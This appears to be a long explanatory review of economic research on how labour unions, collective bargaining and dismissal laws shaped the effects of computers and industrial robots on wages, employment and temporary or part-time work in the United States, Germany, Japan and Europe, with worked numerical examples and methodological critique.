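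But the example depends on the equipment helping the worker, and a high wage also gives the firm a reason to replace the worker altogether. A wage floor that leads a shop to give its cashiers better scanners could also lead it to install self-checkouts, and economists cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger. Acemoglu's evidence was also indirect, because he inferred differences in technology from pay and the supply of skills without observing what firms had bought.

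His argument also weakens the usual rule for interpreting international comparisons. As Green and Sand describe it, the rule is to attribute changes common to all countries to technology and differences between countries to institutions. But if institutions affect which technology firms choose, some of those differences are due to both institutions and technology.

### Bargaining coverage and routine jobs

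The early studies grouped workers by education, but later research grouped them by task because many workers who did routine tasks, such as bookkeepers, were not the least educated. Parolin (2019), in *Automation and occupational wage trends*, used the task approach to study how collective bargaining affected pay in automatable occupations, with data on 15 OECD countries and the 50 American states from the 1980s onwards.

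Parolin ranked occupations by routine task intensity. The best-known version of this index, which David Autor and David Dorn used in 2013, starts from ratings of how much routine, manual and abstract work an occupation involves:

routine task intensity = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

In an invented example, a clerk rated 6 for routine work and 2 each for manual and abstract work would score ln(6) − ln(2) − ln(2), or about 0.4. A manager rated 2 for routine, 1 for manual and 8 for abstract work would score about −1.4. International studies often apply American ratings to every country, which assumes that a clerk in Lyon does much the same work as one in Ohio.

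Parolin found that bargaining coverage mattered more for wage growth in highly routine occupations than in others. These occupations also lost coverage faster when national coverage declined. The two effects multiply. Suppose an agreement raises pay by 10% in routine jobs and 5% in others, and coverage falls by 20 percentage points in routine jobs and 10 in others. Average pay then falls by about 2% in routine jobs but only 0.5% in others.

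For the United States, he estimated that if union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level, earnings in highly routine occupations might have grown as fast as those in low-paid occupations between 1984 and 2015. Instead, they fell behind. The estimated effect is large, but it rests on correlations. The places where unions declined may also have lost factories to foreign competition, which would have held down pay in routine jobs whatever the unions did.

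Parolin also found that gains in relative pay may increasingly have come with a smaller share of employment for routine occupations, a tradeoff Card and colleagues had not found for the 1980s. One possible reason is that computers became cheaper and more capable, so firms had better alternatives to expensive clerks. A shrinking employment share also makes the pay figures harder to interpret. If the lowest-paid clerks lose their jobs first, the average pay of the remaining clerks rises even if none of them gets a raise.

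### How much of American inequality is due to computers?

American researchers still disagree about whether technology or the decline of labour institutions did more to increase wage inequality. In *The causes of rising wage inequality* (2017), Tali Kristal and Yinon Cohen studied 43 American industries from 1968 to 2012, using direct measures of computer use and union membership. They attributed about half of the rise in inequality to the decline of unions and the falling real value of the minimum wage, and about a quarter to computers.

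Acemoglu and Restrepo came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022). They calculated how much automation had displaced each of 500 groups of workers, based on the group's routine jobs and industries. Falling relative wages among groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries accounted for 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980. The relationship held when they controlled for the decline of unions.

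These percentages are shares of different totals, so they could both be roughly right. Kristal and Cohen compare industries to explain why pay became more unequal within them. Acemoglu and Restrepo study why some groups of workers fell behind others, so their figure leaves out inequality between people of the same age, sex and education.

Measurement affects the answer too. Acemoglu and Restrepo again infer much of the automation from falls in labour's share, so they may count some union decline as automation. Controlling for union membership removes only part of this problem, because a union can lose bargaining power long before it loses members. Kristal and Cohen may instead give technology too little weight, because they measure computers on desks and may miss industrial robots and other machinery.

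A deeper problem is that the effects of automation and of union decline may depend on each other. Suppose a machine operator earns $20 an hour under a union contract. If a machine that can do the job appears but the contract still protects the wage, the operator still earns $20. If the contract lapses but there is no such machine, the firm still needs the operator and keeps paying $20. The wage falls to $15 only if both happen. Because the operator would have kept the $5 if the machine had not appeared or if the contract had survived, researchers could correctly attribute the whole loss to either automation or union decline. Parolin's finding that coverage matters most in routine occupations suggests that actual wages behave at least partly this way.

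Cause may also run in both directions, since high union wages can make machines worth buying, and those machines can then weaken the union. But according to Nickell and colleagues, American bargaining coverage had already fallen from 29% in 1960 to 21% in 1980, before personal computers were common. It then fell to 17% by 1994, while Canadian coverage went from 40% in 1980 to 36% in 1994. Canadian firms could buy the same computers, so computers alone can hardly explain the decline in American coverage.

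The effect of the minimum wage is easier to separate from that of technology. Congress left the federal minimum at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while prices rose by more than 40%. That was a political decision, and the inequality it caused would have arisen with or without computers. But it mainly affected the lowest-paid workers. It explains much less about what happened to middle-paid bookkeepers and machine operators, whose unions declined while computers were taking over their tasks.

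## Why did robots cost jobs in the United States but not in Germany or Japan?

Robots are easier to compare across countries than computers, because the International Federation of Robotics, a trade association, counts them by industry in about 50 countries. The federation counts a machine as an industrial robot if it works without an operator and its owner can reprogram it for different manual tasks, such as welding or packaging, which excludes looms and elevators.

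The best-known studies of robots reached different results. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that robots reduced employment and pay in the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found no effect on total employment in Germany, which uses far more robots per worker. *Robots and employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that robots raised employment in Japan. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) found no significant overall loss of jobs across 17 countries. German employees have stronger unions and more protection against dismissal than American ones, so labour institutions were an obvious possible explanation.

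| | Period | What the study compares | What it uses to predict robot adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1990–2007 | 722 local labour markets | Adoption in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden |
| Germany | 1994–2014 | 402 local labour markets | Adoption in seven other European countries |
| Japan | 1978–2017 | Industries and local labour markets | Falling prices of different types of robot |
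| 17 countries | 1993–2007 | 14 industries in each country | How much of an industry's work robots could do |

### The American losses

The industry body's figures do not show how many robots each American town has. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted the number from the local mix of industries:

exposure = sum over industries of (share of local jobs × growth in robots per thousand workers)

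In an invented example, car plants add 50 robots per thousand workers, and no other industry uses any. A town where car plants provide 20% of jobs has an exposure of 10 robots per thousand workers, and a town where they provide 2% has an exposure of 1. If employment falls further in the first town, the method attributes the difference to the extra nine robots per thousand workers.

They used robot adoption in the five European countries as an instrumental variable. Using it excludes adoption for purely American reasons, such as carmakers automating because their unions push up wages.

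One more robot per thousand workers reduced the local employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, relative to other areas. The employment loss was about six jobs per robot, only a little over a third of them in manufacturing. Many of the others disappeared from construction, shops and personal services, because people who had lost jobs or pay spent less.

The national effect is smaller, because cheaper goods and higher profits also benefit people in other areas. Using a model that accounts for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The fall in employment equals 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 in total. The national figures are less certain than the local ones, because they depend on assumptions, such as that robots cut costs by 30%.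 The German study measures only local effects, so its results are comparable with the local US estimate of six jobs per robot, not the national estimate of 3.3.

Areas that would later be exposed to robots were not already losing jobs between 1970 and 1990, which supports the finding that robots cost jobs in the United States. The car industry accounts for two-thirds of the differences in exposure between areas, so anything else that hurt car towns could distort the estimate. But robots in other industries had a similar effect.

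When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the data to 2014, the effect on employment was 40% smaller and the effect on wages 40% larger. They suggest that wages kept adjusting in the affected areas, which brought back some of the jobs. One would expect this in a country where few rules stop pay from falling, but the study does not compare areas with strong and weak unions.

### German factories lost jobs too

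In Germany, one more robot per thousand workers raised local employment by an estimated 0.07% over 20 years, with a margin of error from about −0.3% to +0.4%. The equivalent American estimate was a fall of roughly 1%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Dauth and colleagues estimate that each robot in Germany eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, while employment in the rest of the local economy grew by about two jobs. Nearly all of this growth was in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security. Neither estimate is statistically significant under the stricter of the study's two methods of calculating standard errors. Some of the service jobs may also not be new, because a plant that outsources its cleaning moves jobs from manufacturing to services without creating any. Dauth and colleagues think automation may have encouraged this outsourcing.

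The effects of robots on jobs in the United States and Germany differed more outside factories than inside them. Each robot eliminated roughly two factory jobs in the United States and 1.7 in Germany, though Dauth and colleagues estimate a bigger gap, with German displacement about half the American level. Outside manufacturing, the American areas lost about another four jobs per robot, while the German areas gained two.

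This fits poorly with the idea that unions or dismissal rules saved German jobs, because these should matter most in the factories that bought the robots. Unions and dismissal rules may have helped indirectly, since factory workers who kept their jobs also kept spending. That could explain why German shops and restaurants did not suffer as American ones did, but it cannot explain why business services grew.

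Institutions do seem to have affected which German workers were harmed. People who worked in manufacturing in 1994 were more likely to be at the same plant 20 years later if their area was more exposed to robots. Most of this increase came from workers who changed occupation within the plant, usually to one with less routine work. Over the 20 years, workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure spent about 171 more days with their original employer than workers in an industry at the 25th percentile.

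More than half of the fall in manufacturing jobs came from factories hiring fewer of the people who started work after 1994. More of them went into services or to university instead, so they did not necessarily end up worse off. This resembles the outcome at the invented plant, where the union agreement ruled out dismissals.

Protection at one plant did not help workers who had to leave it. They found it harder to get another manufacturing job and lost earnings. Over the 20 years, machine operators in a highly exposed industry lost about 41% of one year's pay compared with operators in a less exposed industry, although the average manufacturing worker lost little.

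### More and less unionised German regions

To test whether institutions were responsible, Dauth and colleagues divided the regions by union density, using a 1993 household survey. The table shows how one more robot per thousand workers changed manufacturing employment by 2014, as a percentage of its 1994 level.

| | More unionised regions | Less unionised regions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers still at their 1994 plant | +0.26 | +0.13 |
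| Workers who moved to another manufacturing plant | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| People who started work after 1994 | −0.13 | −0.42 |
| Others | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Manufacturing lost about a third as many jobs in the more unionised regions as in the less unionised ones, and the increase in workers staying at their original plant was twice as large. Both results fit the institutional explanation, as does Findeisen and colleagues' finding that works councils made existing workers less likely to leave a plant when it automated.

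But the difference between the two totals is smaller than its margin of error. The regions may also differ in other ways. Dauth and colleagues treat union density as a rough indicator of several things that protect incumbent workers, including works councils, and do not claim that unions caused the gap.

Young people also lost fewer factory jobs in the more unionised regions. If unions had protected incumbents at the expense of entrants, young people should have lost more. The comparison covers only manufacturing, so it does not test whether unions affected the growth of services that set Germany apart from the United States.

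### Japan and the 17 countries

Adachi and colleagues used robot prices to study the effects of robots. Carmakers do a lot of welding, while electrical machinery firms do a lot of assembly, so when welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, the car industry adopted robots faster. They found that falling prices increased both the number of robots and employment, because the firms became more productive and expanded. In an early version of the study, employment rose by 0.28% when lower prices led firms to use 1% more robots, according to ITIF (2021), an American think tank.

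The different method may partly explain why Japan's result differs from the American one, but it probably isn't the whole reason. Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's approach to Japanese regions and still found no clear relationship between robots and total employment, and a positive one in manufacturing.

Japan does not fit a simple institutional explanation. Its unions, like American ones, mostly bargain with single companies rather than across whole industries, as German unions do. Large Japanese firms have traditionally avoided layoffs, which would explain why factories kept workers but not why they hired more.

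Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth across 17 countries. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of hours worked declined. This does not contradict the American result, because gains in some countries can offset losses in others in an average.

The study also relies heavily on comparing industries that use many robots, such as car making, with industries that use almost none, such as education. These industries differ in many other ways. When Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) kept only the industries that had adopted robots, the effect on wages became negative. They also advise caution about one of the two instruments.

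### Exports, robot makers and ageing

Germany and Japan differ from the United States in more than their labour institutions. Both export a lot of cars and machinery. If robots reduce the labour needed to build a car by a fifth, a plant has to sell a quarter more cars to keep its whole workforce (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). That is easier for a company that sells all over the world.

The German data partly support this explanation. The growth in services came almost entirely from robots in the car industry. One more car-industry robot per thousand workers raised employment outside manufacturing by about 0.7%, while one more per thousand in other industries raised it by less than 0.1%. Both eliminated similar numbers of factory jobs. Dauth and colleagues suggest that the car industry benefited from a large export market. Even so, robots in other industries did not reduce total employment nearly as much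 as robots did in the United States.

Dauth and colleagues' result also barely changed when they controlled for trade with China and Eastern Europe. The control removes the effect of a general export boom in those markets, but it is a weaker test of whether robots increased sales by making German cars cheaper. German and Japanese exporters might also have taken business from American factories, but Acemoglu and Restrepo obtained similar estimates when they controlled for exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea.

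Germany and Japan may also have avoided job losses because they build robots as well as using them. RIETI, a Japanese research institute, considers Japan unusual because it adopted robots very early and makes them at home. Making robots creates jobs in designing and building them. However, these jobs affect a comparison of local areas only if they are in the same places as the factories that use the robots. Finland and Sweden also export more than six times as much in robot-related parts per worker as the United States, so robot-making does not distinguish Germany and Japan from those countries.

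Ageing may matter too. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that countries such as Germany, Japan, France, Italy and South Korea adopted robots sooner because they were running short of middle-aged production workers. If a robot replaces a welder who is retiring, nobody has to lose a job. This would also fit Germany, where factories shrank by hiring fewer young people. The effect of ageing is hard to separate from that of dismissal rules, because both lead firms to shrink through retirement.

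### Differences of period and method

The German study ends seven years later than the American one, but this does not explain their different results. When Dauth and colleagues ended their analysis in 2007, the same year as Acemoglu and Restrepo, they still found no loss of total employment, and the fall in manufacturing jobs was smaller than over the full period.

*The impact of industrial robots on EU employment and wages* (Chiacchio, Petropoulos and Pichler, 2018) is harder to reconcile with an institutional explanation. It applied the American method to Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden up to 2007 and found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the employment rate by 0.16 to 0.20 percentage points. This is a local estimate, so it should be compared with the American local estimate of 0.39 rather than with the similar national figure.

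Robots therefore reduced employment in this group of European countries, at about half the American rate, even though collective agreements cover nearly every employee in France and most in Sweden. Chiacchio and colleagues found no robust effect on wages, whereas American wages fell. This is consistent with European agreements having stopped pay from falling, but the estimate is too unclear to rule out an effect on wages.

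The effects also changed over time. Antón, Klenert and colleagues (2022), in *The labour market impact of robotisation in Europe*, found mostly small negative effects on employment in European regions between 1995 and 2005, and mostly positive ones between 2005 and 2015. National bargaining systems and dismissal laws change slowly, so they alone cannot explain this reversal. Either something else changed, such as the robots or the demand for what they made, or the institutions had different effects in different conditions.

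The apparent change may also not be real. Antón and colleagues warn that the size and even the sign of their estimates depend on the specification, the countries and the years. In Germany, adding the years after 2007 made the estimated manufacturing losses larger, the opposite of the European pattern.

### What can a comparison of a few countries establish?

Comparing the United States, Germany and Japan is enough to reject the idea that robots have the same effect on employment everywhere, but not to identify which national difference is responsible. Germany and Japan both have big export industries, robot makers and ageing workforces, and three countries are too few to separate the effects of these from one another or from those of labour institutions. Exports explain the German service jobs at least as well as institutions do. Institutions explain more convincingly why incumbent workers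 in Germany kept their jobs, although ageing and the value of experienced staff could have had the same effect.

Comparisons within a country are more informative because they hold much of this constant, but so far they conflict. In Germany, factory job losses were smaller in regions with stronger unions. In the United States since 1980, Huetsch found that higher unionisation among exposed workers was associated with a faster decline in overall employment and with larger losses for young workers relative to older ones. Huetsch attributes this to unions making layoffs expensive, which leads firms that expect to automate to stop hiring early.

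The effects of robots may depend on employers' power as well as unions'. In *Monopsony and Automation*, Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023) found that robots reduced American jobs and wages considerably more in areas where a few employers dominated the labour market. Unions and works councils might make more difference there, because workers have few other employers to turn to, but none of these studies tests that. Lewandowski and Szymczak's comparison of workers within 13 European countries comes closer to isolating the role of unions.

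## Do strong unions soften the effect of robots on European workers?

Strong unions probably do soften the effect of robots on the kind of contract people work under. Lewandowski and Szymczak found that robots increased atypical employment in Europe, meaning temporary jobs and short hours that workers did not want, and that the increase was smaller among groups with more union members. But the effect is small, and the result for unions depends heavily on Sweden.

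Studies of employment disagree on whether unions protect incumbents at the expense of entrants. Leibrecht, Scharler and Zhoufu (2023), in *Automation and unemployment*, found that automation was associated with higher unemployment where collective bargaining was weak, and that coordinated bargaining weakened this link. They found no sign that incumbents gained at entrants' expense. Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022), in *Robots and Unions*, did find signs of this, with robots and strong unions together associated with fewer industrial jobs for young and less educated workers.

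### Which workers were exposed to robots?

A robot can take over a welder's work but not an accountant's, even if both work for the same carmaker. Lewandowski and Szymczak therefore measured exposure in two steps, first for industries and then for their 390 groups of workers in 13 EU countries. For each industry in each country, they calculated:

adjusted robot growth = (robots added ÷ workers in 2006) − (output growth × robots per worker in 2006)

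In an invented example, an industry with 10,000 workers goes from 20 robots in 2006 to 60 in 2018, while its output grows by 50%. It has added 4 robots per thousand workers. Because it started with 2 per thousand, it would have needed 1 more per thousand just to keep up with output. Its adjusted growth, the increase beyond that, is therefore 3 robots per thousand workers.

The second step assigns this growth to groups of workers:

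exposure = sum over industries of (share of the group working there × the group's specialisation in routine jobs × adjusted robot growth)

Before adding up exposure across industries, they compress the robot figures with the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works for negative ones, which arise when output grows faster than the stock of robots. It turns the 3 in the example into about 1.8. Suppose 20% of men in their thirties with secondary education work in the industry, and they are 1.5 times as likely to do routine jobs there as the average worker. Their exposure from this industry is 0.20 × 1.5 × 1.8, or 0.54. If 5% of women graduates work in the industry, and they are half as likely as the average worker to do routine jobs there, their exposure is about 0.05. The average exposure in the real data is 0.17.

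The outcome is the change in the share of workers in atypical employment between 2006 and 2018. On average, this share rose by about 2 percentage points, from 10.7%. Among workers in their twenties it rose from 15.6% to 20.1%, and it also rose quickly among people with little education. It rose most in Greece, Belgium and the Netherlands, and fell in most of Central and Eastern Europe. The European labour force survey does not identify zero-hours contracts or sham self-employment, so these figures miss some of the least secure jobs.

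Across all the groups, the correlation between exposure to robots and the growth of atypical employment is weak and insignificant. It becomes clear when the economists compare groups within the same country and allow for age and sex.

The main estimates use Lewandowski and Szymczak's "technological leaders" instrument, which is based on the leading country in each industry. It gives the exposure each group would have had if its industries had kept pace with those leaders. For nine of the 16 industries, the leader was a country outside the sample, such as Austria or Slovenia.

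### The effect at different levels of union membership

The main estimate, leaving out the controls, is:

change in atypical employment = 4.19 × exposure − 0.20 × exposure × union density

In a group with no union members, robots therefore increase atypical employment by 4.19 points per unit of exposure. Each additional percentage point of union density reduces this effect by 0.20 points, so it reaches zero at a density of about 21% (4.19 ÷ 0.20). The last column of the table gives the equation's results for a group with average exposure (0.17).

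| Union density | Country with about this density | Effect per unit of exposure | Effect at average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | +4.2 points | +0.7 points |
| 7% | France, Czech Republic | +2.8 | +0.5 |
| 16.8% (sample average) | Italy | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| 21% | Netherlands | 0 | 0 |
| 43% | Belgium | −4.4 | −0.7 |
| 58% | Sweden | −7.4 | −1.3 |

At the average union density, most of the harm disappears, but Sweden and Belgium pull that average up. In France, Spain, Estonia, Lithuania, Hungary and the Czech Republic, fewer than 8% of workers belonged to a union, and the equation predicts a clear increase in unwanted temporary and part-time work.

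The negative estimates for Belgium and Sweden are harder to believe. A strong union may well stop a firm from replacing permanent jobs with temporary ones, but it is less obvious why robots would then make temporary jobs rarer than they would have been without robots. The equation assumes that the effect falls in a straight line as union density rises, so the estimate has to turn negative at a high enough density. The true effect might instead fall to zero at a density of 20% or 30% and stay there.

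Unions seem to matter mainly for temporary contracts. When Lewandowski and Szymczak split the outcome into its three parts, robots had a significant effect only on involuntary fixed-term work (2.07 points per unit of exposure), and each percentage point of union density reduced that effect by 0.10. The union estimate for part-time work was close to zero. The abstract lists both part-time and fixed-term work as the main channels, but the evidence for part-time work comes from estimates made without the instrument.

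This pattern fits the theory that firms value staff partly because staff numbers can be adjusted faster than machinery, since fixed-term contracts make that adjustment easier. A union can bargain over how many such contracts a firm uses. Short hours may be harder to bargain over, perhaps because many jobs with short hours are in shops and restaurants with few union members.

### How much depends on Sweden?

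The result for robots holds up in several tests. With the alternative instrument, which uses only countries outside the sample, the estimates are 4.11 and −0.20, almost the same as before. Lewandowski and Szymczak also checked whether any modern investment would have produced the same pattern. Spending on brands and staff training had no significant effect on atypical employment, so the result for robots does not simply reflect well-managed firms that invest a lot.

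The result for unions is less robust. When the economists left out Sweden, the moderating effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They report the same result when they leave out Romania, but their working paper contradicts itself on this. Their tests of dismissal laws also exclude Romania, for lack of data, and in those tests the union effect is −0.21 and clearly significant.

The finding loses statistical significance when Sweden is excluded, but it may still be right. Few countries have strong unions, so removing the most unionised one removes much of the variation used to estimate the effect. But Sweden also differs from Lithuania or Spain in many other ways that could explain the result. For instance, it pays unemployment benefits through union-linked funds, which may make it easier for a Swede to refuse a bad job offer.

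Sweden also had far more robots than Lithuania to begin with. *Robots, ICT and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements study of 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2020, shows that the effect of robots on employment depends on how many robots an industry already had and how much it invested in information technology. If the same is true of their effect on contracts, some of the moderating effect that Lewandowski and Szymczak attribute to unions might be due to an early start with automation.

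The 21% threshold is also only a rough figure, because it depends on how union density is measured. It comes from a survey that asked people whether they belonged to a union. When Lewandowski and Szymczak used the OECD's national figures instead, the union effect was slightly stronger (−0.25), but the effect of robots without unions fell to 3.11 and was no longer significant. That puts the threshold at about 12%, and among the countries whose density they list, only Estonia and Lithuania are at or below it. Robots would then have reduced atypical employment almost everywhere, which contradicts the paper's main finding. Density itself also differs between the two sources. Italy's is 17% in one and 34% in the other.

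Still, both sources suggest that robots do less harm to contracts where more workers are in unions, and this conclusion is more reliable than any particular threshold.

### Did dismissal laws matter?

Lewandowski and Szymczak tested whether strict dismissal laws could explain the union result by replacing union density in the equation with the OECD's scores for employment protection. None of the scores had a significant moderating effect. The strictness of rules on permanent jobs is also almost uncorrelated with union density across these countries, so dismissal laws are unlikely to explain the result.

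The estimates are too imprecise to support the abstract's conclusion that employment protection "appears to play no role". For permanent contracts, each extra point of strictness on the OECD's scale is estimated to raise the effect of robots by 1.25, with a margin of error from about −1.3 to +3.8. Hungary scores 1.6 and the Czech Republic 3.3, so moving from Hungarian to Czech rules could reduce the effect of robots by about 2.2 or raise it by 6.4. The average effect is only about 3.3, so stricter dismissal laws might remove two-thirds of it or triple it.

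A positive figure would make sense, because a firm that cannot easily dismiss permanent staff has more reason to hire temporary staff when it automates. The data cover 12 countries with one strictness score each, and the highest score is only about twice the lowest. Union density varies much more, from 9% to 67% in the OECD's figures, which makes its effect easier to detect.

### How much atypical employment is due to robots?

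In the abstract of their working paper, Lewandowski and Szymczak attribute about 1–2 percentage points of atypical employment to robots, but the estimates in their detailed results are smaller. They compare the change in atypical employment that their equation predicts with the change it would have predicted if technology had stayed at its 2006 level. The difference ranges from a fall of about 0.5 points in Belgium, Germany and Sweden to a rise of just over 0.6 points in the Netherlands and Greece. Automation explains only about 4% of the variation between countries.

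The larger figure may come from an earlier draft. The abstract of the September 2024 version of *Automation, Trade Unions and Involuntary Atypical Employment* already attributes 1–2 points to robots. In a Polish summary of that draft, Lewandowski and Szymczak (2024) reported effects of more than one point and calculated that atypical employment in Sweden and Belgium would have been 1 to 1.5 points higher with weak unions. They revised the paper in December 2024 and may have left the old figure in the abstract by mistake. *Industrial Relations* published the paper online in December 2025. The working paper's page notes the publication, but the figure there is still 1–2 points.

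The two figures may also measure different things, because the smaller one covers software and databases as well as robots. The estimated effect of software is −5.65 points per unit, though this is not statistically significant. At the average software exposure of 0.12, it would lower atypical employment by about 0.7 points, as much as robots raise it in a group without union members. Robots alone might therefore have added a point or more in some countries. But the paper's introduction attributes 1–2 points to automation as a whole in the most affected countries, and the detailed results do not support that.

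Only 13.5% of German workers in the survey belonged to a union, well below the 21% threshold, so the equation predicts that robots would have increased atypical employment in Germany. Yet according to the introduction, automation reduced atypical employment in Germany, Sweden and Belgium, mainly because unions in those countries are strong. Either the exposed German workers were much more likely to belong to a union than the rest, or the fall comes largely from the uncertain software estimate.

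On either figure, robots were a minor cause of the growth in atypical employment. It grew by more than 30% in Greece, the Netherlands and Belgium, and most of that growth must have come from something else, such as the financial crisis in Greece. Even if unions had prevented all the harm robots did to contracts, most of the increase would still have happened.

### Unemployment under weak and strong bargaining

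Atypical employment is measured as a share of people who have jobs, so it cannot show whether unions left anyone without a job. Leibrecht and colleagues looked at unemployment instead. They divided 37 OECD and EU countries into four types by whether unions were strong or weak and whether wage bargaining was highly or weakly coordinated. They then used a dynamic panel model, which follows countries over time and accounts for the tendency of high unemployment to persist from one year to the next.

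Leibrecht and colleagues found that more automation was associated with higher unemployment where collective bargaining was weak. The link was weaker in coordinated systems, especially for workers with medium skills, whose jobs many economists consider the easiest to automate. One would expect this if coordinated unions accept smaller pay rises when jobs are at risk, as Blanchard and Wolfers had argued about earlier shocks. Leibrecht and colleagues found no indication that unemployment rose among outsiders, which would be expected if unions had mainly looked after their own members.

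By contrast, Haapanala and colleagues found that unemployment fell as countries added robots, but fell less where unions were strong. They studied 27 European countries and the United States between 1998 and 2019. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall in unemployment of about 2.8 points in a country with a union density of 10%, compared with 1.2 points at a density of 50%.

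Robots alone cannot explain these numbers. The average fall across all countries was 2.26 points, or about 23 people per thousand workers, so one robot would have to put 23 unemployed people into work. By comparison, each robot in the United States eliminated about six jobs locally, and German robots had almost no effect on total employment. More likely, firms buy robots when business is good, which is also when unemployment falls. Haapanala and colleagues controlled for economic growth, but perhaps not fully. When they used robot adoption in six other countries as an instrument, the unemployment results were no longer significant.

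Unemployment fell in countries with weak unions, but it had also been higher there to begin with. Where unions were strong, it was low and steady. For people with little education, the highest unemployment rate the model predicts under strong unions is about the same as the lowest under weak ones. On this reading, the study's result is fairly close to that of Leibrecht and colleagues, although the two studies still differ on whether robots are associated with higher or lower unemployment.

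### Did unions protect incumbents at the expense of entrants?

Haapanala and colleagues started from two theories about what unions want. According to power resources theory, a strong and united labour movement improves conditions for all workers. According to insider-outsider theory, unions mostly serve their existing members, who tend to be older and in secure jobs. Under this second theory, a union that cannot stop automation might accept it if current members keep their jobs until they retire, while the firm stops hiring.

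To test this, they divided each country's population into 18 groups by sex, age and education, and tracked the share of each group that worked in industry (manufacturing, mining and utilities). The table shows how many percentage points that share changed with one more robot per thousand workers, calculated from their coefficients.

| | Union density of 10% | Union density of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | +1.3 | −1.8 |
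| Aged 35–54 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Aged 55–64 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Lower secondary education | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Upper secondary education | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| University degree | +1.3 | +0.6 |

Where unions were weak, all groups gained industrial jobs as the number of robots grew. Where unions were strong, older workers and graduates gained jobs, middle-aged workers stayed about level, and young and less educated workers lost them. The difference is statistically clear between age groups but weaker between education groups. These findings also held up best in the study's other tests, including the instrumental-variable test, although they were less certain there.

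For less educated workers, the loss of industrial jobs seems to reflect countries becoming more similar. When robots were growing slowly or not at all, about 21% of these workers had jobs in industry in strongly unionised countries, compared with 16% in weakly unionised ones. Where robots grew fast, the share was 18% to 19% in both groups. Strong unions did not leave these workers with fewer industrial jobs than they would have had under weak unions.

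Where robot use grew fast, the share of under-35s who worked in industry was almost twice as high in weakly unionised countries as in strongly unionised ones. This is the best evidence in the study that protecting existing workers hurt people entering the workforce.

But these are comparisons between whole countries, and Haapanala and colleagues warn against treating them as cause and effect. Many of the weakly unionised countries are in Central and Eastern Europe, where foreign carmakers and electronics firms built new plants in these years. New plants bring robots and also hire young people. The strongly unionised countries are mostly Nordic, and were moving out of manufacturing regardless of robots. A Slovak car plant that opens with 500 robots and a young workforce would produce the pattern in the table even if unions had no effect.

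Studies within single countries avoid this problem, but they also disagree. Dauth and colleagues found that young people lost fewer factory jobs to robots in the more unionised German regions. In the United States, Huetsch found that unionisation went with larger losses for young people. One possible reason for the difference is that German unions often bargain for a whole industry, and so also for the people its firms will hire next.

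Young people who are shut out of factory jobs do not necessarily become unemployed. Haapanala and colleagues found no sign that robots and strong unions together raised unemployment more among the young than among others. Some young people probably studied for longer or found work in services, as young Germans did. Unions can also help reduce staffing without dismissals. In Finland, workers exposed to automation were more likely to retire early, which protects them from unemployment but does not create a job for anyone else.

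### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose two plants each employ 100 young workers, including 20 on temporary contracts who want permanent ones, and both plants buy robots. The first plant, which has no union, keeps 100 young workers but replaces five permanent ones who leave with temporary staff. The second has an agreement with a strong union that limits temporary contracts, so it lets ten of those contracts run out and hires nobody.

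Atypical employment rises from 20% to 25% at the first plant and falls to 11% (10 out of 90) at the second, which is unionised. Lewandowski and Szymczak would correctly conclude that the union protected young workers from bad contracts, and Haapanala and colleagues would correctly notice that the unionised plant now employs ten fewer young people. The results also depend on what happens to those ten, which the two methods treat differently. If they take temporary jobs in restaurants, they still count as atypical workers in Lewandowski and Szymczak's data, which cover the whole economy. If they become unemployed or go back to college, they drop out of the figures, and the union appears more helpful than it was.

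This could reconcile better contracts with fewer industrial jobs for the young, but it can't explain the contradictory results for unemployment, which probably have more to do with method. Suppose a country comes out of a recession with unemployment falling from 12% to 8%, and its firms buy robots as orders recover. Researchers who compare each year with the country's long-run average may attribute part of the recovery to the robots. They are less likely to do so if they account for the previous year's unemployment, which helps them recognise a recovery that was already under way. Leibrecht and colleagues' approach seems better suited to the question for this reason, though it does not by itself explain why firms bought the robots.

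The studies also measure unions differently. Leibrecht and colleagues considered coordination as well as union strength. Haapanala and colleagues relied mainly on union density, which makes French workers look almost unprotected, but their results were similar and slightly weaker when they used an index that also includes how centralised bargaining is. When they grouped countries by type of bargaining system, they found that robots favoured educated workers most in the Nordic countries, Austria, Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. These countries have the most coordinated systems, the kind in which Leibrecht and colleagues saw no harm to outsiders.

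Density and coverage could well have different effects. Members can put pressure on a manager over who gets a permanent contract, while an industry-wide agreement mostly sets pay. Parolin, one of Haapanala's co-authors, used coverage in *Automation and occupational wage trends*, which examined pay in routine occupations. *Mitigating the impact of robotisation on the European labour markets*, published in the *Journal of Industrial Relations* in May 2026, uses both measures, with data on 24.5 million workers in 15 European countries between 2006 and 2018. A sample that large allows precise comparisons between workers in the same country, but it adds less to what is known about national bargaining systems because it covers only 15 countries.

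The timing of union strength measurements also matters, because robots may themselves reduce union membership. Lewandowski and Szymczak used surveys from 2006 to 2010, near the start of their study period. Haapanala and colleagues used each country's average over the whole period, which could include some effect of the robots.

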